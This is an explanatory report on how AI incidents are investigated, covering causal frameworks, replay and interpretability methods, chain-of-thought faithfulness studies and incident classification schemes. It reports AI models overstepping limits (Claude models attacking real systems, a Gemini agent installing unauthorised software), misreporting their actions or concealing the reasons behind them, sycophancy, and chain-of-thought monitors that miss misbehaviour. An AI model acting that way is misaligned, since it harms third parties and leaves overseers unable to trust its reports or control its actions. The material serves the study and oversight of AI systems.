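Anthropic concluded that the incidents reflected "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. These terms can become circular, since saying that a model tends to risk harm does little to explain why it did. They are more useful for predicting behaviour elsewhere. In a recreated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the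 result may not carry over to real websites.

The terms also don't explain where the tendencies came from. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. It found examples in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning, which is evidence that such training helps but doesn't show what caused the problem.

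### Management decisions

HFACS, which Ezell and colleagues cite as an example from aviation, has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences, but their own framework has neither. They describe system factors as design and development choices, but the categories they list, such as training data, prompts and code, are the products of those choices.

An analyst studying the police tip could record the random selection of web pages under "task definition" and the ability to submit forms under "excessive tool access". Neither entry would prompt the analyst to ask who approved running the task on live websites, or what that person knew about the risks. The chain also ends with the harm, so the framework doesn't cover the 81 days before Anthropic notified the police. Change logs record what developers altered but may not record who objected. To find that out, investigators would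 need the records of approvals and concerns that Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve.

The framing also affected how Anthropic explained the cybersecurity incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, and in September it emphasised the models' behaviour. Both causes pass the counterfactual test. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and they also would not have happened if the models had stopped when they found real systems. The first cause calls for better supervision of contractors, and Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

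In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test, which was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Under Ezell and colleagues' framework, an analyst could file the internet connections in both cases under "tools", although the first resulted from a contractor's mistake and the second from a policy that AISI has since dropped.

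Ezell and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, and a category for organisational decisions would be easy to add. They use the categories to decide which records companies should keep, so adding one would affect that advice.

### Changes that looked harmless separately

A fault can also result from a combination of changes that each looked sound. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, or overly flattering and agreeable. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI, after a review, tentatively attributed this to changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

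A hypothetical example shows why such a cause is hard to find. Three changes each add 2 points of flattery, and users object to anything above 5. Each change looks harmless when tested alone, but together they score 6. Removing any one of them would lower the score to 4, so all three count as causes under the counterfactual test, even though each team can truthfully say that its change caused no problem by itself.

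Now suppose each change adds 3 points. Each still looks harmless alone, but the total is 9, and removing any one change still leaves 6, which is unacceptable. So none of them passes the counterfactual test, just as neither the absent gardener nor the dry tap did in the flower bed example.

OpenAI would have to test every combination of changes to separate their effects fully. Three changes make eight versions, counting the unchanged model, and ten make 1,024. Even complete results would not show who should have tested the combined update before its release, which is a management question. Ezell and colleagues use the episode only as an example of system factors.

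### Grading findings by access

OpenAI could examine its own model in full and still hedged with "may have". Outsiders usually have much less to examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) groups investigations by what the investigator can access.

| Access | Evidence | Analysis | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White box | The model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it, as well as logs | Trace behaviour to training data, compare versions, examine internal activity | Detailed and reproducible account of causes |
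| Grey box | Logs, prompts, tool records and stored documents, but no weights or training data | Match up the logs, replay the parts within reach | Partial reconstruction, probable causes |
| Black box | Inputs, outputs and visible behaviour | Probe the model from outside or build a substitute to study | Low confidence |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and describe what each level of access allows at each phase. Investigators should first collect whatever will disappear soonest, such as the text assembled for the model at the moment it acted. An investigator with black-box access also has trouble preserving evidence, because the provider may update the model without telling anyone. Later tests may then examine a different model from the one in the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proof of the model version as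 an unsolved problem.

In the main example, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm has grey-box access, the model's developer has white-box access, and an outside regulator has black-box access. The regulator may need to judge how the firm and the developer acted, but it has the weakest evidence unless they cooperate.

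Most of the causes Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider are security attacks. In the financial example, they include poisoned training data, a corrupted document store and malicious instructions in the model's input, along with a model update and weak checks on the transaction tool. That list is a poor starting point for the police tip, where the task itself led Claude to the form. The levels of access are still useful there, because the police had only the output, while Anthropic had the model, the task and the training records. The police learned that Claude had written the tip when Anthropic told them.

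### What a developer can establish about itself

White-box access does not guarantee a correct finding. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. Outsiders could not easily correct the mistake, because Anthropic did not release the Mythos 5 transcript until it published the September assessment.

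A developer can still establish some facts better than anyone else, including what the model received and did, whether the behaviour recurs when the model is rerun from the same point, and whether its own monitoring would have detected the problem. Anthropic found that one set of new monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Similar reasoning could have misled the Claude models that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, so this finding weakens the evidence that no other serious incidents occurred.

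A developer will find it harder to show that it has judged its own managers fairly, because it both chooses and answers the questions. Anthropic published much that reflects badly on its models and admitted that its pre-release testing had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. Cruise's consultants also reported damaging facts, but nobody had asked them who approved the rule that let the car drive on. For Anthropic, the equivalent questions are who allowed an agent to act on random live websites and who was responsible for checking what it submitted.

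Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four cybersecurity incidents independently. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The interviews could help METR answer questions about management that it cannot answer from transcripts. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension. Unlike the NTSB, METR cannot subpoena witnesses or documents.

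AISI ran the tests itself and reported the behaviour on 4 August. Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October, alongside an independent report. Unlike the Philadelphia police, AISI therefore did not depend on Anthropic to notice the behaviour in its own transcripts and decide to disclose it.

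## Experiments on whether a model's reasoning can be reconstructed afterwards

Anthropic first attributed its models' attacks on real systems to beliefs Claude had stated, then withdrew that explanation as too strong. Investigators have four main sources of evidence about why a model acted, and researchers have tested how reliable these sources are.

| Evidence | How an investigator gets it | What it could establish |
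| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | Read what the model wrote before it acted | Some of the information and steps the model used |
| Later answer | Ask the model why it did it | A lead to check against the logs |
| Replay | Run the model again from the same point with one thing changed | Whether that thing changes how often the act occurs |
| Internal activity | Measure or alter the signals inside the network | Which signals were present, and whether the output depends on them |

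An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the output.

### Planting a known influence

In a real incident nobody knows the true cause in advance, so nobody can check the model's explanation against it. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a cause. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint was probably responsible. They then count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

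Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Some prompts contained worked examples whose right answer was always "(A)", and others suggested an answer. These cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations hardly ever mentioned them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint to test newer models, which developers had trained to reason at length before answering. In cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long, careful-looking explanation may still be incomplete.

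In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these runs in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 74.8 percent, nearly double Anthropic's figure for that model. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed between the two tests.

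The definition of disclosure matters a great deal. Young scored the same runs in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", counted as disclosure, and only the remaining cases went to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement | Disclosed, by phrases and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
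| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data label this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor was among the least disclosed influences by one method and the most disclosed by the other. A model can mention the professor but present its answer as the result of its own analysis, which would count as disclosure only by the second method. An investigator who reports that a model "disclosed" an influence should therefore say whether the model only mentioned it or gave it as a reason.

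Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for key phrases, which appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. An investigator who has only the final answer will therefore miss most of the disclosures.

### Influences that arrive through tools or in passing

Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message, but an agent also reads web pages, emails and files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether the hint's location matters. They asked 15 models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and put the same evidence of the user's views either in the user's message or in a tool result. They counted only cases where the model took no firm side without this evidence.

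When an answer matched the user's views, all 15 models were less likely to have written down a decision to tailor it if the evidence of those views came through a tool rather than in the user's message. They were also less likely to do so if they had to infer the views from raw emails or browsing history instead of a summary. Telling the models to state how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed tailoring less often when the evidence was in the user's message.

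Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and score how much each answer had been tailored. It would score a tailored answer above an untailored one 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought as well as the conversation and the answer raised this by at most two percentage points.

The influence of a passing remark can be even harder to trace. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a remark, for example that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. These remarks reversed 31 to 53 percent of choices, depending on the model. A monitoring model that was given the remark to look for found its influence in the reasoning for only 16 percent of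 the reversals, compared with 93 percent when the models were choosing a software library.

A well-meant instruction can also remove evidence. When Duzan and Stickland told the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, detection in the everyday choices fell to 5 percent, but the remarks changed the choices almost as often as before. If a model's reasoning mentions only practical factors, investigators should check whether the developer asked for that in its standing instructions.

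### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can use a simple hint, such as "the professor says B", without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning if using the hint takes several steps. METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by giving Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that a model had to solve before it could use them.

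Among 21,272 runs with clues the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found three in which a model might have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's because it accepts reasoning that sets out the clue's arithmetic but says the numbers came from a dream. The result supports using a chain of thought to find out what a model worked out, but not necessarily where it got the information.

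Duzan and Stickland found a smaller improvement. They replaced the remark about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt: a company operates the airline, it hires a contractor for ground handling, and the contractor was fined for withholding overtime pay. Detection rose from 12 to 51 percent on the remarks they could rewrite this way. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR's clue supplied the whole answer to an otherwise impossible problem, while the airline's record was one consideration among several. Most models had to write the reasoning out once the chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached 15. More capable models may therefore write out less of their reasoning.

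The chain of thought of an agent that broke into a server over dozens of steps is likely to show much of the planning. It is weaker evidence about a single simple act, such as submitting the form on the Philadelphia police site, because the model may not have needed to write out any reasoning before deciding.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than false, because a short text cannot list everything that affected a large network. They had small models answer the same question repeatedly. For one model and one kind of hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 90 percent.

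That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because an incident leaves only one original explanation. If each explanation had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but the original would still omit it 87 percent of the time. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly helped.

The written steps also do not always determine the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined which reasoning steps affected the result. In 100 examples, 58 percent of responses contained at least one step that mattered much when there was no planted cue, but only 15 percent did when there was one. An explanation could look sensible even if it had no such step.

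Readers can also misjudge what conclusion the reasoning will reach. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a second model predicted whether Google's Gemma 27B would recommend honesty or deception, based on reasoning cut off just before it revealed the answer. In a sample split evenly between the two, the second model correctly predicted about 97 percent of the honest recommendations but only about 53 percent of the deceptive ones.

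### Asking the model afterwards

When someone asks a model why it acted, the model generates new text. It may have the transcript to work from, but the computation that produced the action is over.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such answers by inserting a thought into a model's reasoning. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models normally included Einstein. The researchers added a sentence, written in the model's own voice, saying that it should avoid him. Some versions gave a plausible reason, and others an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in over 99 percent of lists without the inserted thought and in 7 to 44 percent with it.

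The researchers then asked why the name was missing.

| Model | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The models often gave other reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, but the figures alone do not show that. The models had not produced the inserted thought themselves. They also seem to have been asked the question after every altered run, even when the name was still on the list, which would have lowered the rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Even so, an investigator who asked these models would usually have received a wrong answer.

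*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs a real incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory in which the same problem arose. The lab's main agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recommended installing a software tool, and a second agent had told it to stand down. Six hours later the lab's head forwarded a social-media thread about the tool and then wrote "continué", meaning the agent should keep talking. The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started at once. Within twelve minutes it had installed 107 unauthorised components and tried to run an administrator's command.

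The agent first reported the event as a technical failure caused by missing software. In a later structured interview, it described the event as a policy breach. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that investigators should use structured questions, though such questions can suggest the answer the interviewer expects. They based their timeline on system logs and treated the interview as the agent's account, not as evidence of how it had reached its decision. They also accept that one case cannot show whether the forwarded thread caused the installation. The agent already favoured the tool, had unrestricted access, and had been told both to ask first and to be resourceful before asking.

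People also explain choices they did not make. In "choice blindness" experiments, researchers secretly swap the item a participant chose, and the participant then gives reasons for choosing the replacement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers could expose the mistake because they had recorded the original choice separately. An AI agent's logs provide that record.

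A model might still have better access to its own workings than an outsider has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed. In one prominent experiment, Anthropic altered a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed, and sometimes it did. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a comparison in which only the prompt was unusual. Four publicly available models often reported tampering in that case too, so they may have been detecting something odd rather than inspecting their own activity. The researchers could not test Anthropic's model, but conclude that current evidence does not establish that language models monitor their own internal states.

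### Replay

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it. It cites a study of agent failures in which missing checks were also common in successful runs. The paper proposes restarting the agent from the state it was in and changing only the suspected cause, much like Anthropic's resampling.

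*ReplayRCA* (2026) turns this into a procedure:

1. Re-run every recorded action from the start and confirm that the environment responds exactly as it did before.
2. Stop just before the suspect action, replace it with another, and let the same model carry on.
3. Go back to the same point, repeat the original action, and let the model carry on from there too.
4. Compare how often the two sets of runs succeed.

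The third step is a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. Without it, an investigator might credit the new action with a success that trying again would have produced anyway.

The same method can be used to test a suspect input. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files after reading an email. Investigators restore the agent's state and run it 100 times with the email and 100 times with a neutral one in its place. The agent deletes the files in 6 runs with the suspect email and 1 run with the neutral one.

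The best estimate is that the email raised the risk of deletion by 5 percentage points, or sixfold, but this rests on only seven deletions, six with the email and one without. If the email made no difference, each deletion would be about equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. A standard 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about -0.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The email probably matters, but these runs do not rule out that it has no effect. If 1,000 runs of each kind gave 60 deletions with the email and 10 without, the interval would shrink to roughly 3.5 to 6.7 points.

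Investigators also need to report how many inputs they tested. If they tried a dozen harmless emails, chance alone would probably produce at least one split about as uneven as this one.

The original deletion is a separate question. Suppose the true rates are exactly 6 and 1 percent. Of every six deletions with the email, the lower rate accounts for one. The chance that the email made the difference in the original event is therefore at least

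(6 − 1) / 6 ≈ 83 percent

The figure is "at least" five of the six because the email might also have prevented some deletions that would otherwise have happened. If it did, it must have caused more than five. The same calculation gave one in three for the patients who died after delayed treatment.

However, the 83 percent figure assumes that the investigators know both rates. To conclude that the email was more likely than not the cause, they need to know only that it at least doubled the risk, but 200 runs do not establish even that. The email was also not enough by itself, since the agent left the files alone in 94 of 100 runs. The agent's permission to delete files without confirmation also passes the counterfactual test, and may be easier to change.

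All of this also assumes that the replays match the original conditions, which can fail in several ways.

A language model usually assigns a probability to each possible next word and draws one at random, so a single harmless replay proves little. Saving the random numbers can help reproduce the original run, but a single run with a changed input is still not a fair test, because the same numbers then select from different words. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead runs a step many times and measures how the whole range of outcomes changes.

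Even a model set always to choose the most probable word can give different answers to the same prompt. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab that traces this to how servers batch requests. Batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change how the arithmetic rounds. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the text then diverges. Investigators therefore need to control the batching as well as the model's settings.

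A replay may lack context that the agent had during the incident. The agent may have read a web page that has since changed or received an error from a tool that now works. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a provider may route requests between models without showing the user which one answered. If the deletion required an error message that is missing from the replays, the agent will delete nothing in them with either email, and the investigators could wrongly conclude that the email did not contribute.

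A provider may have withdrawn the model version that acted, leaving only a successor to test. After the Minab strike, for example, Vals AI tested a newer Claude model. Such tests show how the successor behaves, but if it does not repeat the act, investigators cannot tell whether the original would have.

### Looking inside the model

A model's developer can also examine the model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that rule-based systems such as the 1970s medical program MYCIN can display the rule they applied, but a language model has no such rule.

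Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a model's method from its internal signals. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of signals estimated the size of the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation did not match this computation. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

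This approach is useful to an investigator because it lets researchers run a counterfactual test inside the model, by suppressing or altering a signal and seeing whether the output changes. However, it requires the model's weights, and adding two numbers is far simpler than deciding to attack a server. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

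*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that tools for translating a model's internal activity into words can find a signal without showing its effect. For example, such a tool might show that a model had registered that a website was real, but not whether this made the model more likely to proceed, less likely to proceed, or had no effect.

A similar tool for image-recognition systems, the saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds by replacing a trained network's settings with random values, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that explains the trained network should then change completely. Some did, including maps based on simple gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel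 affects the output. But maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's higher layers.

These maps still looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, much as a simple edge-finding program would. In a crash investigation, such a map might outline a pedestrian and lead investigators to think the detector had recognised a person, even though the method would have drawn almost the same outline for a network that had learned nothing. Investigators should run the randomisation test on their own method and network before they rely on the map.

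### Applying the four methods to a crash

Conventional pedestrian detectors don't write a chain of thought, but some newer driving systems produce text about what they see and plan. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 17 of 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that used chains of thought treated them as making the system interpretable. If a driving system produced the text "slowing for cyclist" before a crash, investigators could test that explanation by removing the cyclist from the recorded images and running the system on them again. If the system still slowed down and its text still mentioned a cyclist, the text would be poor evidence of why it had slowed before the crash.

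Asking the system after the crash why it didn't brake would add little. Its answer might suggest something worth checking, but investigators would need the original logs to check it.

Replay is the most promising method for crashes, because a car's sensors may already have recorded the inputs. After the Tempe crash, investigators could have run the same version of the software on that night's sensor data with the bicycle removed, to test whether the bicycle had prevented the software from labelling Herzberg a pedestrian. The edited data would have to be realistic for every sensor, or the software might react to the editing rather than to the bicycle's absence.

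Investigators can use recorded data to test a label, but not all of its effects. Once a replayed car brakes earlier than the real one did, its cameras should show a view of the road that nobody recorded. Investigators then need a simulator, and their result depends partly on how it models the car, the road and the pedestrian's movements.

The most useful evidence from inside the detector may be the scores it gave the labels it rejected, which the published Tempe data left out. If "pedestrian" had scored just below the chosen label, a small change to the threshold or the training might have been enough to correct the error. If it had scored near zero throughout, investigators would have more reason to check the training images for people pushing bicycles.

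## Classification schemes for AI incidents, and how far people agree when they assign causes

Investigators use replays and tests of a model's reasoning to examine one incident in depth. Public databases collect hundreds or thousands of incidents, mostly from news reports, and give each a few standard labels so that researchers can count causes and harms. Those counts depend on which events qualify as incidents and on whether two people reading the same reports would choose the same labels.

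### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. An event that could have led to harm but did not is a "hazard". Sidhu and colleagues compare this with the broader definition used by the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of press reports. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set out a stricter test in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

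| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Required link to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | Yes | The AI system led to the harm, "directly or indirectly" |
| AI Incident Database | No, a near miss counts | Someone alleges harm or near harm, and an AI system "is implicated" |
| CSET | No, but annotators record potential harm separately | The harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour |

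The last column matters most for assigning causes. The AI Incident Database could list the Katy crash simply because the driver told police that Tesla's software was on. Under CSET's definition, someone would first have to decide whether the car would have hit the house without the software, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, warn that such questions may be impossible to answer. A strict definition requires a causal finding before anyone has investigated. A looser one avoids this problem but includes events in which AI made no difference.

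The OECD has also applied its own definition of an incident loosely. *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025), an entry in its news monitor, classes Waymo robotaxis driving past stopped school buses as an incident, while acknowledging that nobody had been hurt. It cites "realized harm potential", which sounds more like a hazard.

Researchers who apply the same definition can disagree too. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to three entries in AIAAIC, another public collection. They cover smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI, industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, and a copyright lawsuit over the training of AI models. The paper argues that neither the smog nor the waste resulted from any AI application and that the lawsuit may not fit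 the OECD's definition. But that definition covers the development of AI as well as its use, and it lists harm to the environment and breaches of intellectual property law, so all three entries could qualify.

Repeated failures are also hard to count. The AI Incident Database can group a repeat under the original incident as a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same system, so an editor needs to know the cause to classify it. Waymo's school-bus violation in Austin on 12 January followed a remote agent's wrong answer, but Waymo did not cite such an error when it explained the earlier violations.

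### Schemes for causes and schemes for harms

Some schemes classify incidents by cause and others by harm. In a scheme based on harm, a pedestrian's death is classified the same way whether a detector missed her or a driver pressed the wrong pedal.

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) classifies technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for public reports, which usually reveal what a system was for but not how it worked. The annotator follows these steps:

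1. Record the system's goal, such as translation or autonomous driving.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal and the technologies recorded for them.
3. Use those records and expert knowledge to infer this system's technology.
4. Infer the technical failure in the same way.

In the AI Incident Database's *GMF*, each label is either "known" or "potential". A known failure almost certainly contributed to the incident, and a potential failure probably did. The annotator attaches the passage that supports the label and can explain the choice. In the first 41 incidents, 51 percent of the labels were potential, and each incident had nearly four technical causes on average.

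Marking guesses as guesses is useful, but the lookup in step 2 can spread them. If one annotator guesses that a translation system failed because of a limited dataset, the next may choose the same label because of that guess. GMF also covers only technical failures, so an annotator would have nothing to record for the heart monitor that correctly reported a normal rhythm to a user who was having a heart attack.

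The MIT causal taxonomy, which researchers designed for possible risks rather than past incidents, uses three broader criteria: whether the main cause was an AI, a human or something else, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Under the AI Incident Database's definitions, annotators record how the risk "is presented", so their classifications describe the news coverage as much as the event.

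CSET's framework classifies harm by whether it is tangible and whether it occurred. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, but usually cannot directly observe intangible harm, such as psychological harm. A harm "event" definitely happened, whereas a harm "issue" had a reasonable chance of happening. A "near-miss" is an issue in which harm was imminent. In the AI Incident Database's version, annotators decide whether tangible harm occurred without considering whether an AI was involved, so a dispute about the cause does not affect the record of the harm.

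### The Tempe crash in three schemes

The Tempe crash is *Incident 4* in the AI Incident Database. The MIT codes below come from that entry, and a program assigned them. The GMF and CSET codes are illustrative and based on the NTSB's findings.

| Scheme | Codes |
| --- | --- |
| GMF | Known goal: autonomous driving. Known technology: visual object detection. Potential technology: conditional logic, meaning if-then rules. Potential failure: generalization failure, meaning poor performance on unfamiliar cases |
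| MIT | Main cause: AI. Intent: unintentional. Timing: after deployment |
| CSET | Tangible harm event: a death, directly linked to the AI's behaviour |

The MIT code for the main cause conflicts with the NTSB's statement, which put the operator first and did not list the software. A researcher who counted main causes from the database would record Tempe as a crash caused by AI. The timing code is correct in that the car was on a public road, but Uber had decided before the car set out how the software would treat tracking history and how many people would supervise it.

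GMF describes the engineering most closely, but its labels are not connected to one another. An annotator can record that the software used rules and that its detector probably handled an unfamiliar sight badly. The labels cannot show that a rule erased the evidence of Herzberg's movement each time the software reclassified her. Annotators can create new labels, but one as specific as "discards tracking history" might fit only this incident and so not help people find similar cases.

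The CSET codes record the death and its link to the software, but not why the car failed to stop. None of the three schemes covers Uber's poor oversight of its operators.

### Categories for design and supervision

The methods that analysts applied to Tempe include HFACS, which has no category for design, and AcciMap, which has no fixed categories. Two newer schemes for AI incidents suggest what such methods might include if they were extended to learned components.

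*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 incidents involving children. It groups failures by the stage of a system's life in which they occur: design, development and evaluation, release, or use. Under this scheme, the rule about tracking history at Tempe would be a design failure and the operator's inattention a failure in use, but each incident is assigned only one failure, the one most directly involved in the harm.

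That restriction can hide the easiest cause to fix. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues code this as a reliability failure. They attribute its severity to the school's response procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before armed police responded, but they do not count contributing failures.

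Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, proposes six mechanisms, three of them unintentional. "AI failures" are errors, malfunctions and bias. "Failures of human oversight" are breakdowns in teams of people and machines. "Integration harm" is an unintended result of using a system in a particular setting, which could cover the heart monitor. Tempe fits the first two, and Hoffmann accepts that several mechanisms can operate at once. She checked the list against a random sample of 200 incidents to see whether the mechanisms fit newer cases. This check did not test whether two analysts would choose the same mechanism.

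HFACS would benefit from a design category with separate entries for training data, thresholds and hand-written rules, because faults in each need different repairs. Analysts might still disagree even if the categories were clear. For example, the public record on the Tempe crash does not show which parts of the software Uber had trained, so analysts would have to guess which entry applied.

### How often analysts agree

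Raw percentage agreement can mislead when a label is rare. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) includes an example from a scheme for classifying how organisations respond to incidents. Two annotators judged whether each of 300 records involved protections against conflicts of interest, and they agreed on 291, or 97 percent. Neither applied the label to 290 of the 300 records. At least one applied it to the other ten, but both applied it to only one of them.

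Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses the label, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.970 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964) ≈ 0.17

Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 for the label "incident investigation", where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Microsoft engineers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) reported similar agreement on causes. They sorted 156 serious failures in services that run AI models for customers into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, operations, and the inference engine, which is the software that executes the model. When raters relabelled a random sample of 31 failures, kappa was 0.89, with a 95 percent interval from 0.75 to 1.00.

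The engineers had logs and internal reviews, which annotators working from the news do not. They also made agreement easier by choosing whichever cause came first in the incident's written summary when there were several. Agreement under that rule may show only that two people read the same summary, whose writer had in effect already chosen the cause. Anyone applying the rule to the NTSB's statement on Tempe would choose the operator.

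Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, reports a perfect kappa of 1.00 for a scheme with six classes of failure. Bajaj and one other engineer independently gave the same label to all 20 incidents in a sample. The sample is so small that two people who agreed 86 percent of the time in general would still match on all 20 about once in 20 attempts (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Bajaj also discloses that the second engineer wrote one of the papers the study cites. The full collection has 50 incidents, of which 14 are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised cases.

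Two of the matching labels also show that people can agree without identifying a cause. In both cases, a language model had invented legal advice or citations. The scheme has a class for errors in a model's output, but both annotators chose "safety and compliance" because the consequences were legal, so they classified the harm rather than the cause.

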